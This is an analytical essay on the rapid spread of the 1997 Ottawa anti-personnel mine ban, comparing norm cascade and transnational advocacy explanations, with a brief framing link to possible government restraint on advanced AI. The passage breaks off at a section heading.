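# Why national landmine bans spread so fast, and what the rival explanations imply for AI restraint

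## The weapon, the treaty and what has to be explained

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade anti-personnel mines. Rutherford (2000) notes in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* that as late as 1994 every state accepted the weapon as legal, yet 122 governments signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Scholars of international relations have disagreed ever since about why so many other governments joined, and so quickly. Their disagreement bears on any plan that needs restraint to spread from one state to the next, including proposals that governments ban or pause the development of artificial intelligence above some level of capability or autonomy while allowing narrower tools.

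### What anti-personnel mines do

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge, placed in or on the ground, that its victim sets off. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of such mines defines it as a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition excludes mines that go off under a vehicle, even if they carry an anti-handling device, which detonates the mine when somebody tries to move or disarm it.

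Regular armies have used these mines mostly for defence. A minefield protects an important position or steers attackers onto ground that the defenders' guns already cover. It also lets a commander hold a stretch of front with fewer soldiers and send the rest elsewhere, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025). Armies also scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to make it harder for enemy engineers to remove the larger ones. These uses require specialists, accurate maps and fences, and mistakes can kill soldiers on the side that laid the mines. Australian forces laid an 11-kilometre barrier minefield in southern Vietnam, and between May 1967 and November 1971 its mines killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250.

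Mines harm civilians because they stay live after the soldiers leave. Jody Williams, who coordinated the international campaign for a ban, grants in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that a mine might be militarily justifiable for a day of battle, or even two months. She objects to the harm it does in the years afterwards, when the people walking over it are farmers and children. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) reports that coalition forces broke through the minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003, but those mines and other leftover explosives were still injuring civilians years later.

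The way fighters used mines had also changed. Rutherford dates the shift to the Vietnam War, after which poorly trained forces in long civil wars took up mines because they were cheap. Often nobody mapped or marked the minefields. Some fighters targeted civilians. Guerrillas in Afghanistan mined land to drive people off it, and Croat and Serb forces in Bosnia mined areas to stop refugees of other ethnic groups from coming home.

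The harm from landmines is harder to measure than campaigners suggested. The most reliable figures come from hospitals and surveys of the injured. *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995) reports that mines had wounded 23 per cent of the 14,221 people who sought treatment at four ICRC hospitals between January 1991 and July 1992, and that Cambodia, with 8.5 million inhabitants, had more than 30,000 amputees. Counts of mines in the ground were much less reliable. The first estimate of the mines Iraqi forces laid around the 1991 Gulf War was 9 million, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. Rutherford, who credits the campaigners with the treaty, says they inflated many of their statistics.

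### What a government could commit itself to

A government could act against mines in several ways, some of which required it to give up much more than others.

The mildest national restriction was an export moratorium, a suspension of sales abroad. The government's own army could still lay mines, and the government could lift the moratorium later. The United States adopted one in 1992, and 23 states had done so by January 1996, according to an ICRC statement. Some moratoria covered more than exports. China's applied only to exports, but Croatia's also applied to use, production, stockpiling and import, according to the United Nations list of papers for the 1996 treaty review.

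A national ban is a domestic law or binding policy that takes the weapon away from the country's own forces. Belgium passed the first comprehensive one in March 1995.

A declaration of support commits a government to work for a ban but doesn't require it to give up any weapons. According to a minister's account on openparliament.ca (1996), the fifty countries that backed such a declaration in Ottawa in October 1996 took on an obligation to seek a binding agreement as soon as possible. A vote for a United Nations resolution commits a government to even less. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* reports that in November 1996 a General Assembly committee voted 141 to 0, with ten abstentions, for a resolution urging states to pursue a ban. The United States had proposed that resolution with Canada, but a year later it declined to sign the treaty.

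Signature and ratification belong to the treaty itself. By signing, a government announces that it intends to join. By ratifying, usually after its parliament has agreed, it accepts the obligations as law. Even specialists mix the two up. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December 1997, when 122 had signed it and, by Williams's account, only three had ratified. (Sources also differ by one or two on the number of signatures; 122 is the usual figure.)

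### From the 1980 rules to the 1997 treaty

International law already had rules on mines before the national bans. In the 1970s the ICRC pressed governments to restrict weapons that cause needless or indiscriminate injury, and in 1980 governments agreed on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its Protocol II restricted when and how armies could use mines but did not ban them. Williams thought this approach hopeless because it left commanders to decide, in the middle of a battle, how the law applied. The convention also covered few of the countries where mines did the most harm. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 57 ratifications by the end of 1995, none of them by Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique or Somalia. In 1994, governments preparing to review the convention were still discussing whether to extend the protocol to civil wars, which caused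 most of the harm.

In October 1992 six non-governmental organisations from Europe and the United States founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) with a joint call for a total ban. They were Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Several of them knew the problem at first hand from clearing mines or working with amputees.

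The governments responded with a conference to review the CCW, which opened in Vienna in September 1995. It decided by consensus, so a single objector could block anything, and its agenda covered restrictions on mines but no ban. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference* shows that the delegates in Vienna agreed a new protocol against blinding laser weapons but could not finish the one on mines. They met twice more in Geneva and adopted an amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996.

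The new text had a wider scope, limited transfers of mines and settled who was responsible for clearing them. The American delegate welcomed it, but most other reactions were critical. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, found that it fell short of expectations and did not reflect the groundswell of public opinion for a ban, according to the United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996). The Vatican's declaration, by Etchegaray (1996), was titled *A Deceptive Compromise On Anti-Personnel Landmines*. Johan Molander, the Swedish diplomat who presided over the conference, replied in effect that this was what consensus had allowed.

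So the governments that wanted a ban left the forum. Canada invited them to a strategy conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and at the end the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged everyone present to come back in December 1997 and sign a treaty. Hardly anyone had expected this, according to Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history*, and Axworthy later admitted he had been unsure how it would turn out. Austria already had a draft, which went to governments worldwide in November 1996. A history hosted by the Bulgarian government lists the core group that formed around it: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland.

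Some countries would have preferred to send the matter to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms treaties. The conference also works by consensus, and talks there can last decades. *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford 1999) describes how Mexico led a group of states that kept mines off the conference's agenda in 1997. Mexico wanted the conference to deal with nuclear weapons first, and it expected a mine ban to come sooner through the Ottawa process.

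The rest took fourteen months. Campaigners met in Maputo, the capital of heavily mined Mozambique, in February 1997. Governments met in Brussels from 24 to 27 June and declared that they would negotiate a full ban. In September, 89 of them met in Oslo to settle the text. The United States, which had announced only in August that it would take part, arrived with five linked demands: an exception for Korea, a delay before the treaty took effect, a changed definition of the weapon, stronger verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The other governments rejected the package, and the United States pulled out. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that the dispute did not substantively change the draft.

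The rules at Oslo allowed decisions by majority. Nobody called a vote, but Rutherford thinks the possibility mattered, because a government that wanted to weaken the text knew it would need many allies. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and governments signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. It took effect on 1 March 1999, about half a year after the fortieth ratification, as its terms required. Rutherford calls this the fastest entry into force of any major international agreement.

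### What members have to do

A member promises never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", even in a war of self-defence. It must destroy its stockpile within four years of joining and clear the mined areas under its control within ten, although the other members can grant extensions of up to ten years at a time. It may keep the minimum number of mines needed to train people in detection and clearance. It must report every year on its stocks and minefields, and must punish violations under its own law. Canada's Parliament passed the necessary statute, the *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* (1997), a week before the signing.

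The treaty's closing articles forbid reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from the parts it dislikes. They allow a state to leave by giving six months' notice and its reasons, but a state in an armed conflict when the six months run out remains bound until that conflict ends.

The treaty's enforcement is light. Members can vote to send up to nine experts to investigate a suspected breach, but there is no permanent inspectorate. Rutherford reports that the negotiators chose this deliberately, because they wanted as many signatures as possible to offset the major powers' opposition and intrusive inspections would have deterred some governments. These low demands on members may help explain why so many states were willing to sign.

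### The three puzzles and the rival explanations

The speed is the most obvious puzzle. In July 1995 Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state who headed the American delegation at a UN meeting on mine clearance, told reporters that "an outright ban is impossible" and that a great majority of countries did not favour one. He was probably right about the majority, but 29 months later 122 governments signed a treaty banning landmines.

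Governments signed the landmine treaty without the great powers, which is unusual. Major powers typically start arms control negotiations, as they did with the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Small and medium-sized states led the effort to ban landmines, while the United States, Russia, China and India all stayed outside the treaty. One would expect a government to hesitate before giving up a weapon that the strongest armies intend to keep.

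Military need does not neatly explain which states joined and which stayed out. France and Britain joined, though they had produced mines, as did every other country then in NATO except the United States and Turkey, making fourteen of the sixteen members. Russia's former allies Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined too. The signatories included states with mines all over their territory and states that had no mines and no plans for any. *25 Years Later*, by the demining organisation APOPO, counts 32 states that had not joined by the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary, and most of them neither used nor produced mines.

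Much of the argument over these puzzles is about norms. Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, which here means states. A norm carries a sense of "ought", and when people feel they must justify breaking it, their justifications are evidence that it exists. Their example is the United States, which insisted on keeping mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain itself if it had recognised no norm against mines. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish a norm from the behaviour it may or may not change. A government can sign a treaty without believing that mines are wrong, or refuse to sign and still feel pressure to justify its refusal.

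Three competing explanations all predict a long list of signatures. On the cascade account, norm entrepreneurs (people and organisations that try to persuade others to accept a new norm) won over a critical number of states, and after that tipping point the rest followed largely because others had. On the advocacy account, a transnational network of activists, organisations and sympathetic officials persuaded and pressed governments to join the ban. On the state-interest account, each government weighed its likely losses and gains, and most joined because they would lose little by giving up the weapon.

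## Imitation past a tipping point: the norm cascade account

The standard version of the cascade account comes from Finnemore and Sikkink, who published it a year after governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty. They borrowed its central idea from legal theory, where it described how opinion changes within a single society.

### Where the idea came from

In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, Sunstein (1996) introduced the terms "norm entrepreneur" and "norm cascade". He argues that when dissenting from a norm is risky, many people conform in public while disagreeing in private, so the norm can look secure when few people believe in it. If a small shock lowers the risk, a few people speak out. That lowers the risk for the next few, and eventually the people who keep to the old norm are the ones who meet disapproval. Sunstein's examples include the fall of communism and the attack on apartheid in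 South Africa.

Sunstein also argues that people's choices depend both on the intrinsic value of an option and on how choosing it affects their reputation and self-image. Norms influence both of these effects. He illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. More than a third of the drivers threw the flyers on the street, but almost none did if they had just seen a stranger pick up litter and put it in a bin.

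The same reasoning can apply to landmines. An army might have valued its mines as much in December 1997 as in 1995, while keeping them had become more damaging to its government's reputation.

Finnemore and Sikkink applied the idea to states instead of individuals, and changed it. In Sunstein's cascade, people mostly reveal a view they already held. Finnemore and Sikkink also want to explain why governments that opposed a norm quickly come to accept it. Both could have happened with mines, and we can't tell which from a list of signatures. Some governments may have thought the weapon dispensable all along and waited for other governments to join them, while others may have changed position under pressure.

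### How a norm emerges

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, with a tipping point between emergence and cascade. They argue that different people, motives and mechanisms drive each stage.

| Stage | Who drives it | Why states or people go along | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through organisations | Entrepreneurs act from empathy, altruism or belief in the idea; early adopters become convinced | Persuasion |
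| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimation, conformity, esteem | Socialisation and imitation |
| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | People no longer think of doing otherwise | Training, repetition and habit |

Their main example of a norm entrepreneur is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders regarded captured medics and supplies as spoils of war, so he and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could protect the wounded and still win.

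The Dunant case shows why Finnemore and Sikkink think new norms are hard to establish. A new norm always competes with older norms and with settled ideas about interests. Norm entrepreneurs therefore try to rename and reinterpret a practice, which social movement scholars call framing. They may also have to violate existing standards of behavior, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences, broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes.

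Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build one for the purpose, as the landmine campaigners did, while others use an existing body, whose staff and habits then shape what they can promote. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits. International organisations often have money and leverage over weak states, but campaign networks that deal with powerful states have neither and must rely on persuasion.

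Governments usually have to write a norm into international rules before it can reach a tipping point. These rules define what counts as a violation and how to respond to one. Finnemore and Sikkink do not treat this step as essential. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had a regional commission on women from 1928, as it did in places without such a body.

### The tipping point and the states that matter most

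The tipping point comes when norm entrepreneurs have won over a critical mass of states. Finnemore and Sikkink say nobody can predict the exact number, because some states carry more weight than others. They suggest only that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm, so a norm could pass one third and then stall without contradicting them.

They offer a second way to locate the tipping point, at least where there is a treaty. The number of ratifications a treaty needs to take effect may serve as a proxy for critical mass. The proxy works badly for landmines because the Mine Ban Treaty reached the required forty ratifications about nine months after the signing, which would put the tipping point after most of the cascade it was supposed to start.

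Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose is compromised without that state's support. Britain and France would qualify on landmines because they produced them, unlike a country that neither made nor used them. Finnemore and Sikkink write that the two countries' decisions in mid-1997 to support the treaty "could well have contributed" to the cascade. Britain and France had also been essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention about 130 years earlier. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the ban they consider very influential, especially in Africa.

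However, the first criterion fits the United States, Russia and China at least as well as Britain and France, because a mine ban without those three falls short of its purpose. Finnemore and Sikkink answer that a cascade needs some critical states but not all, and that the landmine norm spread even after the United States refused to support the treaty. That may be right, but it leaves open how many critical states are enough, and which ones. In practice, an analyst can identify the critical states only after seeing whether other states followed them.

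Finnemore and Sikkink think quantitative studies have shown convincingly that norms tip. But they concede that scholars had no theory of why tipping happens and no criteria for predicting where, when or how it will. They tentatively proposed the one-third threshold and the idea of critical states to help fill that gap. Their 1998 cascade account therefore describes a pattern that one can recognise afterwards, but it gives much weaker grounds for forecasting whether a particular norm will spread.

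### Why other states follow

Before the tipping point, a government rarely adopts a new norm unless a movement at home demands it. Afterwards governments adopt it faster, many without domestic demand. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that states that already follow the norm actively push others to adopt it, so they find "contagion", the metaphor some scholars use, too passive. These states praise governments that join and censure those that don't, sometimes adding sanctions or material incentives. Campaign networks and international organisations also press governments to ratify treaties and then monitor compliance. After the first Geneva Convention, for instance, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it documented and publicised violations.

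Finnemore and Sikkink argue that this pressure works because governments care about belonging to a community of states. Once enough states have adopted a norm, following it becomes part of being a normal state, or a normal member of a narrower group such as liberal or European states. They describe three motives states have for adopting the norm.

Legitimation is the most political of these. A government labelled a rogue loses trust and credibility abroad. Citizens judge their government partly by comparing it with others and by what foreigners say about it, so a bad reputation abroad can also weaken a government's authority at home and may make it harder for it to stay in power.

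A government may also conform to show that it belongs. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on experiments in which people made objectively wrong statements to avoid differing from their group. Esteem is a more personal motive, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Campaigners exploit this when they publicly hold a named leader responsible for harm.

The psychological evidence is about individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that it is hard to generalise from individuals to states. They connect the two through individual leaders, which is plausible where one minister can decide the matter but less so where an army, a parliament and several ministries all have a say.

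The three motives also make it harder to separate the cascade account from the state-interest account. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the idea that following a norm is the opposite of pursuing an interest, since a government that joins a treaty to protect its standing is doing both. They also describe norm entrepreneurs as sophisticated calculators who set out to change what other people want. The two accounts still differ on which gains and losses moved governments. Social ones were decisive in the cascade account, and they grew as more states joined. In the state-interest account, the decisive fact was that governments would lose little militarily by joining, which was true for many of them before any other state acted.

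### The evidence from women's suffrage

The best evidence for the change in mechanism comes from the spread of women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which put the tipping point at 1930. Twenty states gave women the vote in the 82 years between the Seneca Falls women's rights convention of 1848 and that date. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, about ten times the earlier average pace.

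The reasons for adoption changed too. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so even where they faced no domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so the most powerful states did not impose the norm on the rest.

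This is stronger evidence than a steep curve alone, since the study compared the conditions under which early and late adopters acted. But other causes may also have contributed. Twenty states made up about a third of the total in 1930, so there were about sixty states then. By 1950 about sixty-eight had women's suffrage, so some of the late adopters must have been new states. A new state writing its first constitution can copy the current model without overturning an existing law, so its choice is weak evidence of what would persuade an established government to change its law. The period from 1930 to 1950 also includes the Second World War, and Finnemore and Sikkink themselves suggest that major wars lead governments to look for new norms.

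### The claim about landmines

Finnemore and Sikkink see the same pattern in the mine ban, but over only a few years. They write that by May 1997 sixty states, about a third of the total, supported a ban. After that point "a norm cascade occurred", and by December the number of supporting states had doubled.

They offer no study of the adopters comparable to the one on suffrage. Their claim rests on one count of supporters, a rule of thumb drawn from other norms, and the events that followed. Whether the pace really changed at sixty supporters depends on what a government had to do to count as one, and on when the other governments decided. Britain and France also made their decisions in mid-1997, so even if the pace did change, we cannot tell from the timing whether the number of supporters or the influence of those two countries mattered more.

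Suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, while the ICBL was less than five years old when the landmine ban reached its own in May 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, while calling the evidence inconclusive, that norms in general now spread faster because communication is easier and international organisations provide more occasions to raise an issue. They point to the norm against violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years. The landmine ban spread much faster still, which suggests that something about this norm or this campaign also made a difference.

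In the last stage of the life cycle, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Few now debate whether women should vote or whether armies may shoot medics. Professional training helps bring this about by teaching soldiers, doctors and lawyers what their profession takes for granted, and repeated practice turns compliance into habit. The mine ban had not reached this stage when Finnemore and Sikkink wrote. Governments were still arguing about it, and the United States was making a case for keeping mines in Korea.

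### Which norms spread

Many norms never reach a tipping point, so the account needs a way to tell which ones are likely to. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several proposals from other scholars.

One condition is clarity. Specific, simple norms should do better than complicated ones. A total ban on a defined weapon is far clearer than the 1980 convention's rules on when and how an army may lay mines.

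Norms also spread more easily if the states that hold them are prominent, meaning that they look successful and worth copying. Governments that feel insecure about their standing should be keener to adopt new norms. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument that Japan has been more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it is less sure of its position as a political leader.

The condition that fits landmines best is that the norm prevents bodily harm. Margaret Keck and Sikkink argued that norms spread well across cultures when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from physical injury, especially if there are few steps between cause and injury. With a mine there are almost none. Finnemore and Sikkink use this to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, failed.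 Norms against smoking likewise grew stronger once people learned that second-hand smoke harms bystanders. Richard Price, who studies weapons taboos, doubts that the nature of a weapon determines whether it becomes taboo, because he considers chemical weapons no more terrible than others that remain legal. But he also found that landmine campaigners used graphic images of injuries to great effect.

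A new norm also spreads more easily if it resembles one that people already accept. The older prohibition of poison helped the ban on chemical weapons gain support. Such links are often not obvious, and campaigners have to build them. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice female circumcision, because the name linked it to male circumcision, which many societies value. They gained support when they renamed it and campaigned against it as violence against women.

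Finally, timing may matter. The end of a major conflict discredits the losers' ideas and opens the way for new ones, and Finnemore and Sikkink expected the end of the Cold War to have this effect.

The mine ban meets nearly all of these conditions, so although it illustrates the account, it does not test it well. The norm was clear, concerned maimed civilians, extended existing humanitarian law and arrived just after the Cold War, so its rapid spread does not show which of these features were necessary. Cases that meet only some of the conditions, such as temperance, are more informative.

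### Later criticism

Finnemore and Sikkink's article had 3,578 citations by April 2024, by its publisher's count. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2019) calls the life cycle a powerful heuristic and a mandatory point of reference but finds its final stage problematic. Much of the criticism of the life cycle concerns what happens after states adopt a norm.

Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that the life cycle model has norm entrepreneurs appear only at the start and work on states from outside. States and individual officials can be entrepreneurs too, as they were in the landmine case, where the Canadian foreign minister set the deadline for the treaty and the Austrian government wrote the first draft. But Finnemore and Sikkink do give campaign networks a role in the cascade, as one of the groups that press the remaining states to join,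 so the objection that entrepreneurs appear only at the start goes too far.

A more serious criticism is that the life cycle model makes what Orchard and Wiener call the "stability assumption". It treats a norm's meaning as fixed once governments have written it into international rules, and assumes states then either follow it or don't. Later research found much more disagreement over what norms mean. Amitav Acharya described how people adapt international norms to local beliefs and practices, which he calls localisation. Alan Bloomfield described "antipreneurs", who defend the existing order by refuting the case for a new norm and resisting precedents that would strengthen it. His example is Russia's resistance to the doctrine that outsiders have a responsibility to protect populations from their own governments.

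Finnemore and Sikkink have a partial answer. They wrote that international norms always pass through domestic institutions, which produce differences in interpretation and compliance, and that norms do not inevitably complete the life cycle. But they also held that domestic influences weaken greatly once a norm has international backing, and later work undermines this claim. If armies and parliaments keep arguing about a norm after their government has accepted it, a long list of adopters may hide large differences in commitment.

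The life cycle also has no stage in which a norm weakens. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), a post on an international relations blog, observes that it stops at internalisation, and credits Ryder McKeown with extending it to cover decline. In *Norm regress*, a study of the prohibition of torture after the attacks of September 2001, McKeown argues that senior members of the Bush administration acted as "norm revisionists", and that one of the strongest international norms lost much of its force inside the country that had done most to promote it. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, suggest that a norm may also weaken when governments challenge it "at the edges" rather than defy it outright.

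Others, such as Percy and Sandholtz (2022) in *Why norms rarely die*, call claims of norm death "empirically incorrect and theoretically misleading". The torture case shows how the two sides can disagree about the same events. American officials reinterpreted the law so that they could call their methods lawful. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, people who feel they must justify themselves still recognise the norm. This is some evidence that the norm exists, but much weaker evidence that it still restrains a government under pressure.

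Panke and Petersohn give a more specific account of when norms die, in which precision can make a norm more likely to die. If a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders and circumstances have changed, a precise norm dies because nobody can reinterpret it to suit the new situation. A vague norm in a stable setting survives strong challenges. The Mine Ban Treaty, a total ban without reservations, is about as precise as a norm can be. That made it easy for governments to understand and copy in 1997, but it also means that a member which later decides it needs mines cannot adopt a looser reading and has to break the treaty or leave it.

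## The campaign as the cause: the transnational advocacy account

In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, campaigners matter most before the tipping point, and governments that have already adopted the norm do much to spread it afterwards. The advocacy account gives campaigners a larger role. On this view, they made mines a public issue, settled on a total ban as the remedy, helped design a negotiation that could produce one, and kept pressing governments until the signing. Rutherford argues that governments would not have been discussing a ban if non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had not raised the issue.

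### How advocacy networks get results

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out the general model in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). They argue that activists, who usually have no troops and little money, try to change what governments know and how governments look to others, and they describe four ways of doing this.

In information politics, a network collects facts and gets them quickly to people who can use them. In symbolic politics, it uses an event or a story to make a distant problem vivid. Leverage politics, according to the summary of the book in *activists beyond borders advocacy* (2012), means linking an issue to money, trade or prestige, or persuading a more powerful body such as the World Bank to apply pressure. Accountability politics means reminding governments of principles they have already endorsed. British campaigners could do this in 1997, because the Labour Party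 had promised a mine ban before winning the election.

In the best-known part of the model, local activists whose own government blocks them ask international NGOs for help. Those NGOs win over foreign governments or international institutions, which then press the activists' government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* calls this the boomerang theory, because the demand leaves the country and comes back with more force.

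Landmines fit the boomerang pattern only loosely. The people who suffered most lived in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, but the six organisations that founded the ICBL were European and American, and an international conference that worked by consensus blocked them. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a pattern that seems closer, in which international NGOs blocked at the international level start the campaign themselves and then take it to particular countries. Pressure still crossed borders. In January 1993 Patrick Leahy, the US senator who led the campaign in Congress, wrote to Handicap International, a French member of the ICBL, to encourage the French government to call for a review of the 1980 convention.

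In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books, Price (2003) finds that activists draw their authority from expertise, moral standing and a claim to represent the people affected. The mine campaigners could claim all three, since several of their organisations cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, and survivors spoke at their conferences. Price also warns against describing activists as people who rely on principle instead of power. He argues that shaming a government is a form of coercion, because it aims less to convince the government than to impose consequences for its policy.

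### Price's four techniques

Price had applied this kind of analysis to mines in an earlier article, *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He identified four techniques campaigners used to change how governments saw the weapon: spreading information, building networks, grafting the stigma of chemical weapons onto mines, and making governments justify keeping them. Rutherford's history of the campaign gives examples of each.

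Information mattered because few people had thought about mines before the campaign. By the early 1980s only one US military manual dealt with mines and humanitarian law together. Much of what campaigners publicised came from people who treated the injured. A study of Red Cross hospitals found that patients with mine injuries needed 103 units of blood per hundred patients, compared with 45 for all war-wounded patients. Such details made mines seem worse than other lethal weapons. Newspapers and broadcasters rarely reported mine accidents before the campaign became prominent, but increasingly treated them as news afterwards.

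The network grew from six organisations in 1992 to more than 1,400 in about ninety countries by 1999. Its breadth was probably more useful than its size, because doctors, refugee agencies, human rights lawyers, environmentalists and churches could each reach officials and voters whom a disarmament group could not. The campaign also recruited supporters who were hard to dismiss as naive about war. In April 1996 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation paid for a full-page letter in the *New York Times* in which fifteen retired military leaders urged President Clinton to support a ban. One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced his government.

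Price uses "grafting" to mean attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. Campaigners compared mines with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and claimed that mines had killed and maimed more people than all three combined. The comparison was timely because a treaty completely banning chemical weapons opened for signature in January 1993, three months after the ICBL's launch. Campaigners could ask why one cruel and indiscriminate weapon should be banned outright while another was only restricted.

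Campaigners also tied the ban to the laws of war. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks that can be expected to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Campaigners argued that mines as a class fail this test, and that no commander can apply it because he does not know who will step on the mine or when. Their other legal argument, that mines are indiscriminate, was easier to dispute. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that no shell, bomb or missile can distinguish a child from a soldier either. But he conceded that mines differ because they last long after a war and cause many civilian casualties. That concession undermined much of his case, because campaigners were trying to draw attention to this delayed harm.

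The fourth technique reversed the burden of proof. Armies had laid mines for decades without having to justify it, but now officials had to explain publicly why they needed them. By 1999 each of the five large states outside the treaty had given a reason. Russia cited its nuclear plants and borders, China cited foreign military interference and national unity, India and Pakistan cited their security, and the United States cited Korea and munitions that mix anti-personnel with anti-tank mines. The day after the Oslo conference adopted the treaty, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, denied in the *Washington Post* that his country was largely to blame for the suffering mines caused.

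A government that has to give reasons for a policy can still keep it. In 1997 the Clinton administration tried to reclassify the anti-personnel mines in its mixed munitions as "submunitions" and anti-handling devices, so that a ban would not cover them. American campaigners ridiculed the attempt. The reclassification effort suggests that the administration found it hard to defend the mines under their usual name, but it also shows how a government can respond to stigma by renaming a weapon and keeping it.

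### Rutherford's two levels of agenda setting

Rutherford organises similar material around a distinction from research on the news media. Coverage can influence which issues people think about, and it can also influence how they think about them. He calls the first effect cognitive agenda setting and the second norm agenda setting, and argues that NGOs achieved both with mines. At each level he looks for the same components:

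| Component | Getting mines onto the agenda | Changing how governments saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: which aspects of an issue campaigners stress | Mines as a new humanitarian problem | Horrible effects, out of proportion to military use |
| Schema: a simple pattern that organises complicated information | Alarming statistics | A contest for leadership between the major powers and the NGOs with their allies |
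| Priming: repeated exposure that brings the pattern to mind | Stories of mine victims | The incoherent arguments of governments opposed to a ban |

The first level needs explaining because mines were not new. Soviet forces used mines irresponsibly in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and in greater numbers than all professional armies did in the 1990s. Fighters in Cambodia also laid huge numbers. Neither case led to international action. Some observers attribute the later attention to new systems that scatter thousands of mines within minutes, but people had laid most mines by hand. Others point to the end of the Cold War, which left arms control negotiators with little else to do. Rutherford accepts that this helped but says it does not explain why governments took up mines and still neglected issues such as child soldiers.

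This is a good argument that the end of the Cold War is not a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the end of the Cold War was necessary. Williams and Stephen Goose, another leader of the ICBL, say that governments were largely unaware of the scale of the problem until the Cold War ended. Many aid organisations also could not work in heavily mined areas until then. So the campaign's best evidence depended on political changes it did not cause.

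At the second level, campaigners had to move landmines from military policy to humanitarian policy. Rutherford traces this shift in the United States to January 1991, when the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children told the Senate about mine survivors in refugee camps on the Cambodian border and called for a ban. Once mines were seen as a humanitarian problem, aid workers and doctors could speak about them with authority, and defence ministries lost some of their control over the policy.

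For the same reason, the ICBL avoided arguing that mines were useless. It never denied that they had some military value, and said only that the harm to civilians outweighed it. A 1996 Red Cross study of the weapon's effectiveness reached the same conclusion, which gave politicians some protection from criticism. Governments that favoured a ban copied this approach because they feared that a debate about usefulness would give the generals a say again and move the negotiations to forums where any opponent could block them. Rutherford criticises American campaigners who later said that mines have "no military value", because the claim invited the debate that the campaign had tried to avoid.

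The governments that opposed a ban never found a good reply. They rarely disputed the humanitarian case. They expressed concern for the victims but argued that their own armies needed the weapon, which Rutherford calls incoherent. That is a little unfair, since a government can consistently believe that irresponsible use causes the harm and that its own use is responsible. But this position takes longer to get across than a photograph of an injured child does, and it was awkward for a government to hold once its allies had given up the weapon.

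### How the ICBL worked on governments

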